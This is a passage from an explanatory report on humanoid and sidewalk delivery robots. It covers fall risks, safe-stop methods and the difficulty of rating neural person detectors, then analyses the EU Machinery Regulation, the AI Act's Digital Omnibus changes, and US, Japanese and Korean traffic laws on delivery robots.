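When distance and force limits fail, a machine normally stops. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on. An ordinary robot arm can usually stop safely in any of these ways, because its brakes lock the joints and its base is bolted to the floor.

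A walking robot's center of mass is often outside the area under its feet, so it needs the next step to avoid falling. It topples if its joints lock mid-stride and collapses if they go limp. Prather and Keller's group therefore says that engineers must generally assume that a locked pose is unstable.

If the courier's center of mass is 0.8 m above the ground, a fall releases up to about 470 J (60 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m). The chest limit permits a contact that stores only 1.6 J in the tissue, about 300 times less. A person under the robot would receive only part of the 470 J, because the ground and the robot's frame would absorb much of it, and a standing person would meet the robot before it had fallen far. But even 1% of the energy would be three times the permitted amount. Speed adds to the danger, since the top of a rigid body of average humanoid height would hit the ground at nearly 7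 m/s if the body toppled, pivoting at its base.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events into twelve types, which give some idea of how humanoids might hurt people. The most common type, with 18 events, is a humanoid falling onto a person. Six events involved stopping or restarting. These figures cannot show how often humanoids fall, because there is no count of the hours the robots worked.

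A protective stop can make a robot fall even if the power stays on. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a very abrupt halt can disturb the robot more than its balance control can correct. Under the distance formula, a courier robot that brakes harder needs less room, but it is also more likely to fall on someone.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes that an emergency stop should start a separate control program that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a stable posture. The program works only from certain combinations of pose and movement, and someone may press the stop button at any moment, so the robot must always stay within those combinations.

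*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a decision about whether to attempt the stop. During a fast run or a sharp turn, forcing the robot to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall. The researchers trained one program to stop the robot and two others to estimate whether it still could. They tested the system on a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, starting it from 179,650 poses and movements taken from motion-capture recordings that differed from the training data. The robot stopped in 96.4% of cases. The estimate had a false-positive rate of 3.89%, so in about one in 26 cases where the robot could not stop, it would still have tried to stay upright.

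This is a good result for such varied starting conditions, many of them harder than ordinary walking. However, about 6,500 stops still failed, and the simulation cannot show what happens when the robot lands on a person. A controlled fall also protects bystanders only if the robot has clear space to fall into.

### Sitting, wheels and lower weight

A humanoid can sit or kneel before cutting its power. If this lowers the courier's center of mass from 0.8 m to 0.4 m, it halves the energy of any remaining fall, and a robot already sitting on the ground can hardly fall any further. The movement needs time, working motors and reserve power, so it suits a lost network connection or a low battery better than a broken knee joint.

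A wheeled base solves more of the problem, because the robot stays upright on level ground without power. Many robots sold as humanoids already have one. But a tall wheeled robot can still tip over when it brakes. If its center of mass is 80 cm up and 25 cm behind the front wheels, it starts to tip at a deceleration of about 3.1 m/s², slightly more than the 2.8 m/s² in the distance example. Putting the battery at the bottom increases that margin. Wheels also work poorly on steps, which is a major reason to give delivery robots legs.

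A lighter robot does less harm in collisions and falls. A 15 kg robot with its center of mass at 0.5 m would release about 74 J in a fall, less than a sixth as much as the courier, but carrying a 10 kg parcel would raise its total weight by two-thirds. Prather and Keller's group also suggests soft contact points and airbags.

A company that only needs to deliver parcels along a level sidewalk would do better with a low, light robot on wheels. Legs are worth the added risk mainly where the route has stairs.

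### How engineers rate a safety function

A safety function is any control function that protects people, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. ISO 13849-1 rates these functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest, by how often they are likely to fail dangerously. After a dangerous failure, the protection would not work when needed, but an accident follows only if someone is in the way at that moment. IEC 61508 defines a similar scale, the safety integrity level (SIL).

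Robot arms typically need level d for their most important safety functions. This level roughly corresponds to SIL 2 and allows one dangerous failure every one to ten million hours. DGUV's guidance also specifies a category 3 design, in which a single fault does not disable the protection. Designers usually achieve this with two channels that check each other, such as two separate circuits that can each stop the arm.

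A million hours is more than a century of operation for one robot, but a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day reaches 3.65 million hours in a year. A function at the weaker end of level d could therefore fail dangerously three or four times a year across the fleet.

The method works well for relays, brakes and sensors because their makers can estimate how often the parts wear out or break. Balance is harder to rate. Prather and Keller's group observes that it depends on what the robot is doing and on the ground under it, so a robot can fall even when every component works. The group therefore considers a success rate more suitable than failures per hour, but found no standard test for measuring that rate.

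*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* proposes an external supervisory system, built entirely from certified parts, that signals the humanoid to stop. Engineers can rate this system by the usual methods, but they have no failure rate for the balance control that has to carry out the stop. The paper concludes that nobody could justify claiming level e for the whole robot.

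On a wheeled robot, such a supervisor could cut the power, but on the courier it can only send a request to the balance control. For now, the study recommends limiting how often the robot has to make such stops, keeping it to speeds from which it can recover, and providing physical protection against falls. A learned monitor of the kind tested on the simulated G1 may reduce the remaining risk, but according to the study it does not supply the failure rate that certification needs.

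### Why a learned person detector is hard to rate

The distance method depends on detecting people. A safety laser scanner detects any object in its field, whether a person or a trash can, and its maker can calculate how often its parts will fail. The scanner is enough in a warehouse aisle that should be empty. On a sidewalk, a scanner alone would make the courier robot stop for every lamppost, so it also needs cameras and a neural network trained on examples to recognize people.

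Such a network can miss a person even when nothing is broken. The person may be crouching, half hidden behind a stroller or wearing a costume unlike anything in the training images. A second copy of the same network offers little protection, because it would probably make the same mistake. Taking many pictures a second doesn't help much either, since whatever hides someone in one picture often hides them in the next.

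If the courier passed 100 people an hour and every missed person counted as a dangerous failure, level d would allow at most one miss in 100 million encounters. A detector that found 99.9% of people would miss one every ten hours. This comparison is strict, because most people the detector misses will walk past unharmed, but it shows that a high detection rate can still fall far short of a safety rating.

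Proving the lower rate would also take a long time. To be 95% confident of fewer than one miss in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without a miss. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would take 300 days to reach that total, and someone would have to check that the robots hadn't missed anyone. A software update could change the detector's behavior and make much of that evidence obsolete.

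In a robot run by a large AI model, a misclassified object can lead to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions, according to *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers. The survey concentrates on deliberate attacks, such as image patches that hide an object from a detector. Of the 29 attacks on visual perception that it tabulates, 15 altered digital images and 14 manipulated something in a physical scene, sometimes a simulated one. These experiments show that an attacker can fool a detector, but a safety rating would require knowing how often the detector misses ordinary pedestrians in rain or at dusk.

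Carmakers have a standard for the same difficulty, ISO 21448, which covers systems that are unsafe even though nothing has failed. Developers look for situations that the system handles badly, then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. Prather and Keller's group wants a similar approach for humanoids and says current robot standards do not come close to setting a target success rate for identifying people nearby. EU machinery law has requirements on stability and on detecting people, but it does not provide the missing test.

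In the meantime, a manufacturer can design the robot to depend less on the detector. A rated speed limiter could hold the courier to 0.36 m/s whenever a simple distance sensor registered anything close by, whether or not the network recognized a person. The network could make the robot more cautious, for example by giving children extra room, but could never lift the limit. The courier would be slow on a crowded sidewalk, and the risk of a fall would remain.

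## What EU machinery law requires of a mobile robot

EU law makes safety a condition of selling a machine. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will set the safety requirements, replacing a directive from 2006. The directive's rules for moving machines were written for machines with a driver, who might ride on the machine, walk beside it or steer it by remote control. The regulation adds rules for machines that travel on their own.

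A robot that reached the EU market under the directive before that date may stay on sale, so both generations of robot will be on sidewalks for some time. We assume here that the courier goes on sale after the change.

A mobile robot counts as machinery, which the regulation defines as linked parts, at least one of them moving, with a drive other than human or animal effort. A machine that lacks only the software for its planned application also qualifies, so a manufacturer can't avoid the classification by shipping the robot without its AI model. The company that builds the body therefore has a full set of duties even if someone else supplies the software.

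### From essential requirements to the CE mark

Annex III of the regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements. Unlike standards, these are binding, but most of them set goals without giving measurements. For example, the annex requires that a machine not fall over but specifies no tilt angle or push test.

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment and then reduces the risks in the same order as in the draft of ISO 13482, with safe design first and warnings last. The assessment must cover risks to every "exposed person", meaning anyone, including a bystander, in the area where the machine could hurt them. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the assessment should also cover software updates the manufacturer foresees and the ways a learning robot is meant to change.

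Where the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet a requirement in full, a general clause requires the manufacturer only to come as close as possible. A two-legged robot needs this clause because nobody can yet build one that never falls. But the annex sets no limit on the shortfall, so the manufacturer has to argue in its technical file that the machine comes close enough, and the national authority that checks products on sale may disagree.

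Manufacturers can more easily show that a machine complies by using harmonized standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a machine built to one of them meets the requirements the standard covers. If the standards bodies fail to deliver a requested standard, the Commission may write "common specifications" with the same effect.

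The courier's manufacturer has little to rely on so far because the ISO drafts that would suit its robot are unfinished. The European Commission asked for the first standards on autonomous mobile machinery by 20 January 2026. According to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from CECE, the association of European construction equipment makers, in April the Commission planned to carry over most of the directive's standards. It was also checking them for gaps, including on AI safety functions and autonomous behavior. If it finds a gap in a standard, it will list that standard with a restriction.

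Official guidance is incomplete too. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, reports that four draft chapters of the official guide were approved on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished, and the editors had not fully agreed on AI safety functions. At an April meeting of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, participants asked whether the guide could impose binding requirements; according to IBF Solutions, it cannot.

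Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the robot. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement unless the identification number of an outside body follows it, so a city inspector can see who did the checking. Because the courier comes from outside the EU, its importer must make sure that the assessment took place and the papers exist, and must add its own name and address. An importer that sells the robot under its own brand takes on all the manufacturer's duties.

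### When an outside body must assess the robot

For most machines, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. Annex I lists the exceptions, for which the manufacturer may or must involve a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has approved. The list includes chainsaws, vehicle lifts and several kinds of press. It does not include delivery robots or humanoids, so the courier's manufacturer may in principle assess it without a notified body.

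The main exception is for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", which a notified body must assess. This applies whether a company sells the system separately or builds it into a machine. For a built-in system, the body assesses only that system, not the rest of the robot.

A person detector that keeps learning in the street clearly belongs in this category. A detector that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before it leaves the factory is a less clear case. The recitals exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network fits the first half of that phrase but fits the second half poorly, because nobody programmed its responses one by one. The recitals' reasons for requiring outside assessment include opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen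 network has both.

The narrower reading still seems stronger, since "self-evolving" is the word in the binding text and a frozen network does not evolve by itself. Freezing the network also has a safety benefit, because the detector on the street is the one the manufacturer tested. But it does not make the detector better at finding people, and under the narrower reading it exempts the manufacturer from an outside check.

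| Safety software | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Built in, follows fixed rules | The robot's manufacturer |
| Built in, trained and then frozen | The robot's manufacturer, on the narrower reading |
| Built in, keeps learning after sale | A notified body |
| Person detector sold separately, does not evolve | Its own maker, if it follows a harmonized standard for such devices that covers all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |

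Oddly, the last row means that a frozen detector may need assessment by a notified body when a supplier sells it as a separate safety device, but not when the courier robot's manufacturer develops the same detector in-house.

The Commission can add new categories to Annex I. Outside assessment becomes compulsory for a category that presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonized standards or uncertainty in the methods of risk assessment. A humanoid in a crowd seems to meet both conditions. However, the Commission must also consider at least four years of accident data, and humanoids have barely been among the public that long. A member state concerned about a type of machine can require the Commission to examine it, but not to change the list.

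### Balance, power cuts and lost connections

Section 1.3.1 of Annex III requires a machine to be stable enough to avoid "overturning, falling or uncontrolled movements" during transport, assembly and any other action involving the machine. If its shape does not make it stable enough, the manufacturer must provide a way to anchor it. Anchoring works for a robot arm on a factory floor, but not for a delivery robot, which has to move around.

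The annex does not settle whether balance that depends on powered control counts as stability. Section 3.4.1, on mobile machines, requires that "uncontrolled oscillations" of the center of gravity must not affect stability, which suggests that controlled ones, such as those in walking, are acceptable. The courier can therefore probably comply while all its systems are working.

Under section 1.2.6, an interruption of the power supply or the network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A courier robot that collapsed mid-stride would breach this, but one that sat down on reserve power when its battery ran low or its connection failed could comply. The section also forbids the machine to drop anything it is holding, so the robot must keep hold of its parcel as it sits down.

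Section 1.2.1 extends this to faults in the control system. If a single computer controls the courier robot's balance and crashes, the robot falls. A second computer would help with that, but not with a broken joint, for which the manufacturer would have to argue that the state of the art offers no way to prevent the fall. That argument would be weak on a route without stairs, where a wheeled robot could make the delivery.

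Section 1.2.4 generally requires the manufacturer to make the machine cut power to its motors after a normal stop, which could make the legged courier fall over. But section 3.3.3 exempts the "travelling function" of mobile machines from section 1.2.4, so the courier may keep its legs powered and stay standing when it stops walking. The exemption doesn't cover its arms, but they may stay powered if there is an operational reason and the control system monitors the stop.

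The instructions must also state the conditions in which the robot is stable, including during foreseeable breakdowns. A manufacturer that can vouch for stability only on dry, level paving must say so, and a contractor that sent the courier robot out in snow would then be using it outside its intended use. Sales literature may not contradict the instructions on safety, so that manufacturer could not advertise the robot with a video of it walking across ice.

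### Limits on task, movement and learning

Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. After that, neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in ways that could be dangerous, even while the robot is learning. For example, a delivery robot with a speed limit near pedestrians must not learn to relax that limit to finish its round sooner.

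Machines with self-evolving behavior or logic that can work at different levels of autonomy face stricter rules. They may not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". In a warehouse, this space is the floor between the walls. For the courier, a map of approved sidewalks, shops and lobbies could define the space. Satellite positioning among tall buildings can be wrong by more than the width of a sidewalk, so the courier would also need cameras that recognize the curb.

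The task may be harder to define than the space. A vision-language-action model will accept both "deliver this parcel to the lobby", which is a defined task, and "help the customer", which hardly is. The manufacturer could restrict the courier robot to a list of delivery jobs. A general-purpose humanoid, sold to do whatever its owner thinks of, is hard to reconcile with this rule.

The same machines must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software, and this data must be kept for a year. Every machine with safety software must have a second log that records interventions and new versions of the software, and this log must remain available for five years after each upload. Both records may be used only to show an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine conforms. The Machinery Regulation gives an injured pedestrian no right to see them.

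A delivery robot whose software no longer learns might be exempt from the limit on its movement space and the requirement to keep records for one year, because both rules apply only to "self-evolving" systems. Its manufacturer would still have to take account of the risks of the area in which it moves, and describe its travel areas and danger zones in the instructions. Those duties apply to every autonomous mobile machine, but they do not stop the robot from leaving the area.

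### Detecting people on a sidewalk

Section 1.3.7 requires the manufacturer to adapt its protection against contact so that it suits people who share a space with the machine without working with it, which includes bystanders. The protection must also address psychological stress, such as the fright of finding a humanoid close behind you. The section sets no limit on force, speed or distance, so the manufacturer may cite the 0.36 m/s benchmark for the courier, but the law does not require it.

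Under section 1.1.6, a self-evolving robot should also, where relevant, respond to people appropriately through words, gestures or movement. It must tell its operators what it is about to do, but Annex III defines operators as the people who run, move or maintain the machine. This excludes pedestrians, who need the information more because they have to guess which way the robot will step.

Section 3.3.3 contains the most important rule for sidewalk robots. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices intended to detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk. It must do both if the risk assessment requires it. Unlike a warehouse, a sidewalk cannot be enclosed this way, so a robot there needs the detection devices.

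The regulation does not specify how reliably the devices must detect people. They need only be "intended" to detect "any human", which describes their purpose and does not require them to succeed every time. The text sets no performance level, permitted miss rate or minimum range, and it does not mention rain or darkness.

Other sections cover equipment failure. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, and the failure of a component must stop the moving parts. These rules suit a laser scanner, but a neural network can fail to detect a child even when every component works, and then it gives no stop command. The manufacturer might still breach section 1.2.1, which says errors in the control logic must not lead to danger, but only if an authority accepts that failing to detect a child is an error in the logic.

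A more workable interpretation of these rules than a strict or loose one is that the manufacturer must derive a detection target from its risk assessment and then prove that the detector meets it. A strict reading would keep every camera-guided robot off the street, since none detects everyone, while a loose one would allow any camera. The target could reasonably depend on speed, since a slower collision does less harm. Performance level d, the usual rating for robot arms, is an obvious reference, but even a detector that rarely misses anyone may fall far short of it.

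Until a harmonized standard sets a numerical target, two manufacturers could choose targets that differ by a factor of a thousand and both apply the CE mark. The difference might become known only if an authority asked for their technical files.

### The supervisor at a distance

Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function, a device through which a person elsewhere receives alerts and can order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. No other orders are allowed, and these must be possible only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, and the regulation sets no limit on how many robots one person may supervise.

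If the courier's remote operators also steer it around a pile of scaffolding, the regulation would probably treat them as drivers, a term that includes people who guide a machine by remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop "automatically and immediately" if the driver loses control or an expected signal fails to arrive in time. Such an abrupt stop can make the courier fall.

It would be simpler for the manufacturer to limit the remote operators to the supervisor's role. The operators could choose a safe spot on the far side of the scaffolding and let the courier robot find its own way there. The robot has to perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor has given the order.

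Two rules can conflict when the courier loses its connection. Under section 3.2.4, the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. If the courier loses its network link halfway across a street, the supervisor no longer receives anything, so the function has arguably stopped. But halting in the roadway would create the hazard that section 1.2.6 forbids. The rules are compatible if walking on to the curb counts as part of shutting down safely. That reading seems sensible, and the unfinished guidance on autonomous machines would be a good place to confirm it.

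### Changes after the sale

Robots change after purchase more than most machines, through new software as well as new parts. Under the regulation, a change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires further protective measures. These must be either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a change in the course of business becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine and must assess it again.

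If the contractor bolts a tall parcel rack to the courier robot's back, the rack raises the center of mass and the robot needs a new balance program to stay safe. The contractor then counts as a manufacturer and is responsible for the technical file, the declaration of conformity and the CE mark. The AI supplier could also become a manufacturer if it sent out an update that the robot's manufacturer had not foreseen. An update that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, but it belongs in the original risk assessment.

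Under this definition, the contractor could argue that an unplanned update was not a substantial modification if it made the courier walk faster and closer to people, and so increased the risk, but did not obviously require a new protective device. Importers and distributors have less room for that argument, because they count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

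Moving a robot to a new place does not count as a modification. If the retailer buys a humanoid whose instructions restrict it to warehouses and sends it down the street, the retailer has changed neither the hardware nor the software. The manufacturer should have considered that misuse if it was readily predictable, but the regulation does not treat the retailer as a manufacturer or require a new assessment. This is a serious limitation because the danger a mobile robot poses depends so much on its surroundings.

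### What the regulation leaves out

Several exclusions in Article 2 matter for public robots, though they are narrower than they may look:

- Motor vehicles, and two- or three-wheelers and quadricycles, are outside the regulation where they come under EU vehicle approval law. In the recitals, the European Union keeps other road vehicles inside it, except for risks from circulation on public roads. A sidewalk robot without type approval is therefore covered as a machine, but its risks in traffic may not be.
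- The police and military exclusion applies to machines "specially designed and constructed" for those purposes. An ordinary four-legged robot that a police force buys from a catalog stays within the regulation, as does a shopping center's security robot.
- Research machines are exempt only if the manufacturer designed them specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A university that sends its prototype across town cannot rely on this.
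- The stage exclusion is for machinery that moves performers during artistic performances, such as a rig that flies an actor over the audience. A humanoid that dances at a shopping center is giving the performance itself and does not appear to qualify.

The regulation also excludes some household appliances because other EU product laws cover them. This could make it unclear whether the regulation applies to a humanoid for the home, but it doesn't affect the courier robot.

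At trade fairs, exhibitions and similar events, member states must allow companies to display machines that do not comply, as long as they put up a visible sign stating that the machine does not comply and is not yet for sale. The organizers must take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations. The European Union explains in the recitals that such a display "would not present any safety risk". That is true of a lathe on a stand, but it may not be true of a 60 kg humanoid walking among visitors. A month of real deliveries would not count as a display, because the first use of a machine for its intended purpose is "putting into service", and the machine must comply by then.

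Article 5 lets member states set requirements to protect people when machinery is installed or used, as long as those requirements do not allow modifications incompatible with the regulation. Under Article 4, however, member states may not keep a compliant machine off the market or out of service for safety reasons that the regulation already covers.

It can be hard to tell which of the two articles applies to a national rule. A ban on delivery robots outside a school at closing time is a rule on use. A national law that every courier must carry a particular brake looks more like a product requirement, which Article 4 is meant to prevent. A weight limit of 40 kg for robots on sidewalks falls between the two, since it regulates where robots may go but keeps the courier off sidewalks entirely. Traffic law determines whether the courier may use the sidewalk, even if it has a CE mark.

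### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for "high-risk" AI, including rules on data quality, human oversight and record keeping. These rules were due to apply directly to safety-related AI in machines, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where they do not apply directly. The Commission must now add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, laws it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules take effect for AI in other products.

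AI in a product is high-risk in this sense only if the law requires an outside assessment of the product on health and safety grounds. If the courier robot doesn't need that assessment because its network is frozen, its AI is not high-risk, and the new requirements will not apply to it either. The meaning of "self-evolving", which is uncertain, therefore affects who assesses the robot and may also determine whether AI-specific safety rules ever apply to it.

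Some of the AI Act still binds robots directly, but for a high-risk safety system in a machine, the Omnibus leaves only a handful of articles in force. One of them, the new Article 60a, lets member states permit tests in real conditions before a system goes on sale, under a plan agreed with an authority. People on a sidewalk could therefore meet a robot whose assessment is not yet complete.

The general rules still apply to the courier's other AI, such as the software it uses to talk to customers. The contractor must take measures to support the AI literacy of its staff, including the remote operators. People must be able to know that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and the provider of a synthetic voice must mark its output as artificial. The Act's bans, including those on certain biometric practices, also apply. If the courier identified people by their faces from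 a distance, that function could itself be high-risk under a separate list of uses, whose rules take effect on 2 December 2027.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change for machinery as a short-notice amendment that long remained contentious. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change creates two years of limbo. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. The article also warns that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

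EU machinery rules apply in Northern Ireland, and a note published by its Assembly reports that industry welcomed the Omnibus because it aims to simplify compliance. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer will not have to carry out two assessments, one of its AI safety component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP adds that the high-risk requirements will remain, since the delegated act has to incorporate them.

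Both sides overstate their case somewhat. The two-year wait exists mainly because the high-risk rules were postponed for all products, so leaving machinery under the AI Act would not have shortened it. The final text also resolves the worry about brakes, because AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if its purpose is convenience. Products that stayed under the AI Act avoid duplicate procedures too, since the AI checks are part of the existing product assessment. Machine builders mostly gain a single set of requirements.

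A stronger objection is that the list of AI Act requirements the Commission must carry over is incomplete. According to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the list includes data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, risk and quality management, monitoring after sale, and the reporting of serious incidents. But the European Union left out the duties for businesses that use high-risk AI, and the rule that a company supplying an AI model must agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information and technical access it needs. These omissions matter more for the courier, which has both an outside contractor and an outside AI supplier, than for a machine whose maker develops and runs everything itself.

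The Omnibus also has no fallback if the Commission is late. High-risk AI rules no longer apply directly to machinery, so a missed deadline would leave machines without them after August 2028, while medical devices and toys would have them. Until the delegated act applies, the manufacturer must alert the authorities if it has reason to believe its robot breaks the Machinery Regulation and endangers people, but the regulation does not generally require it to report injuries.

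## Pedestrian, vehicle or machine: the legal status of a robot on the sidewalk

Whether a robot may use the sidewalk depends on traffic law, not on its CE mark. Traffic law assigns parts of the street to categories of user. Pedestrians may use the sidewalk and the crosswalks, while vehicles may use the roadway and mostly have to stay off the sidewalk. A delivery robot does not clearly fit either category, because it has no driver on board and is not a person on foot. Until a legislature puts it in a category, its operator cannot be sure where it may go.

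A robot's legal category affects what it needs to operate and where it can travel. A motor vehicle usually needs registration, insurance and lights, and it has to travel among cars, where a knee-high robot moving at walking pace would be in danger. A pedestrian needs none of this and has the right of way at a crosswalk. A robot that fits no category can operate only as long as local officials tolerate it, and that can change after a single bad accident or an election.

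### Pedestrians with fewer rights

Most US states with a law on delivery robots treat them as pedestrians that must yield to human ones, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*. Florida's section on *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (Florida Statutes, 2025) is typical. It gives the robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian but requires it to yield to pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with them or with traffic. A driver who must stop for a person at a crosswalk must therefore also stop for a robot. Such stops can hurt people, as reportedly happened to bus passengers in Tallinn when their driver braked for a delivery robot.

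The Code of Virginia gives robots a pedestrian's "rights and responsibilities". Missouri's law, as reprinted by the legal website Counsel Stack, mentions only the responsibilities, so a Missouri driver might argue that a robot has no right of way.

A robot cannot pay a fine, so a person or company must be responsible for its pedestrian duties. Florida requires each robot to carry a plate with a unique number and the operator's name and contact details. Utah's law, also on Counsel Stack, excludes from its definition of an operator both the customer and anyone who only arranges and dispatches a robot. Under that definition, the courier robot's operator would probably be the contractor, not the retailer.

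Florida also bars a robot from the sidewalk unless its operator is "actively controlling or monitoring" it. The West Virginia Code has a similar rule. The courier's remote operators help only when it gets stuck, so the contractor would have to pay people to watch the rest of the trip to comply in Florida. The statute does not specify how many robots one person may watch.

The Florida Senate's 2026 bill *CS/CS/CS/SB 1220* proposed to require only that a human operator be "capable of" controlling and monitoring the robot. This would let one person stand by for a large fleet, but it would also remove the person most likely to notice that a robot had failed to detect someone.

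Florida, West Virginia, Virginia, Utah and New Hampshire all set the same minimum for liability insurance, $100,000. In Florida, West Virginia and New Hampshire that sum is for the "combined operations" of all the operator's robots, so it does not rise with the size of the fleet. An operator with 100 robots could comply with $1,000 of cover per robot. Large companies may well buy more, but one serious hip fracture could use up the legal minimum. (Whether the insurer pays at all depends on who is liable.)

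### Weight and speed limits

States differ far more on weight and speed. Pennsylvania allows robots of up to 550 pounds at 12 mph on the sidewalk, while Washington State's limit is 120 pounds. A bill from the Wisconsin Legislature (2017) set a lower limit of 80 pounds without cargo. The table adds two national laws from Asia and shows whether the 60 kg (132-pound) courier meets each limit.

| Place | Size limit | Speed limit among pedestrians | Does the courier fit? |
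|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 550 lb (250 kg) | 12 mph (19 km/h) | Yes |
| Washington State | 120 lb (54 kg) | 6 mph (10 km/h) | No, by 12 lb |
| Wisconsin (2017 bill) | 80 lb (36 kg) | 10 mph (16 km/h) | No |
| Japan | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide, 120 cm high | 6 km/h | Not at the height of an average humanoid |
| South Korea | 500 kg | 15 km/h | Yes, once certified |

A robot at Pennsylvania's weight and speed limits carries about 60 times the kinetic energy of the courier at its normal walking pace. It would need more than 6 m to stop, given the reaction time and braking rate assumed earlier for the courier. No sensible company would run such a robot through a crowd, but the law leaves that decision to the company.

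Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in April 2023 to create a category of small remotely operated vehicles. These vehicles must follow pedestrian rules and give way to people on foot, and their operators must notify the prefectural public safety commission before using them. Each robot must have an emergency stop button. This requirement suits wheeled robots better than two-legged ones, which may fall on the person who presses the button.

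Under an amended South Korean law on intelligent robots, in force since November 2023, a robot needs an independent safety certificate before it may use the sidewalk as a pedestrian, and its operator must have insurance. This approach is closer to product law than the American statutes are. Korea's generous weight limit is easier to defend because someone other than the manufacturer has tested the machine.

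### Europe without a common category

EU law has no category for sidewalk robots, so each member state applies its own traffic law. Germany does not require registration for motor vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h, but it generally expects vehicles to use the roadway. A company that wants to run a slow robot on the sidewalk therefore needs an exemption from the local authorities. When Starship tested robots in Hamburg in 2016 and 2017, a person had to walk with them.

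England tolerates delivery robots on the footway, although they may be illegal there. They have run in Milton Keynes since 2018 with the local council's cooperation. The Highways Act of 1835 forbids driving a carriage on the footway, and whether a robot is a carriage is debatable. Tolerance has worked well for Starship, but an operator with a less popular robot would have little to rely on in court.

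Regulation (EU) 2025/14, the European Union's *Approval and market surveillance of non-road mobile machinery circulating on public roads* (2024), creates a common approval for self-propelled machines that travel on public roads "with or without a driver", so it seems at first as if it might help with sidewalk robots. The EU adopted it because the machinery directive covered the safety of such machines at work but not in traffic. Sidewalk robots face the same gap under the newer Machinery Regulation.

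But the regulation excludes nearly all delivery robots. It leaves out machines with a maximum design speed of 6 km/h or less, on the reasoning that risk rises with speed. It also leaves out machines intended primarily to transport goods other than tools and materials for their own work. A delivery robot falls under the second exclusion even if its maximum design speed is 15 km/h.

The remaining machines are built to do work. A driverless street sweeper with a top speed of 10 km/h would need approval if it went on sale after the regulation starts to apply in early 2028. A fast security robot might need it too, if patrolling counts as "performing work". For small series of up to 70 machines per type a year in each member state, the manufacturer may follow national law, if there is any. Member states may still ban an approved machine from public roads because it has a fully automated driving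 system.

In the EU city, then, the courier's place on the sidewalk depends on national traffic law and probably on a local permit.

### State laws that limit cities

State law may limit an American city's power to regulate robots. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* says that Virginia's state code allows the robots in the county. West Virginia forbids local authorities to restrict the hours or zones in which robots operate. A milder law from the New Hampshire General Court (2022) prevents cities from banning robots but lets them impose reasonable restrictions after hearing from the people affected.

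Florida Statutes (2024) allow robots on city sidewalks but let cities adopt rules for their safe operation. Coral Gables, near Miami, used that power to set a 7 mph speed limit and to forbid robots to stand in one place for more than 30 minutes unless they are collecting or delivering food. The city cannot ban the robots or limit their number, according to the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*.

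The 7 mph speed limit is a modest achievement. Serve Robotics, which runs the robots, wanted 8 mph, and the lower speed cuts the energy of a collision by less than a quarter. The vice mayor, Rhonda Anderson, had mainly complained that robots block the sidewalk, which a speed limit does not prevent.

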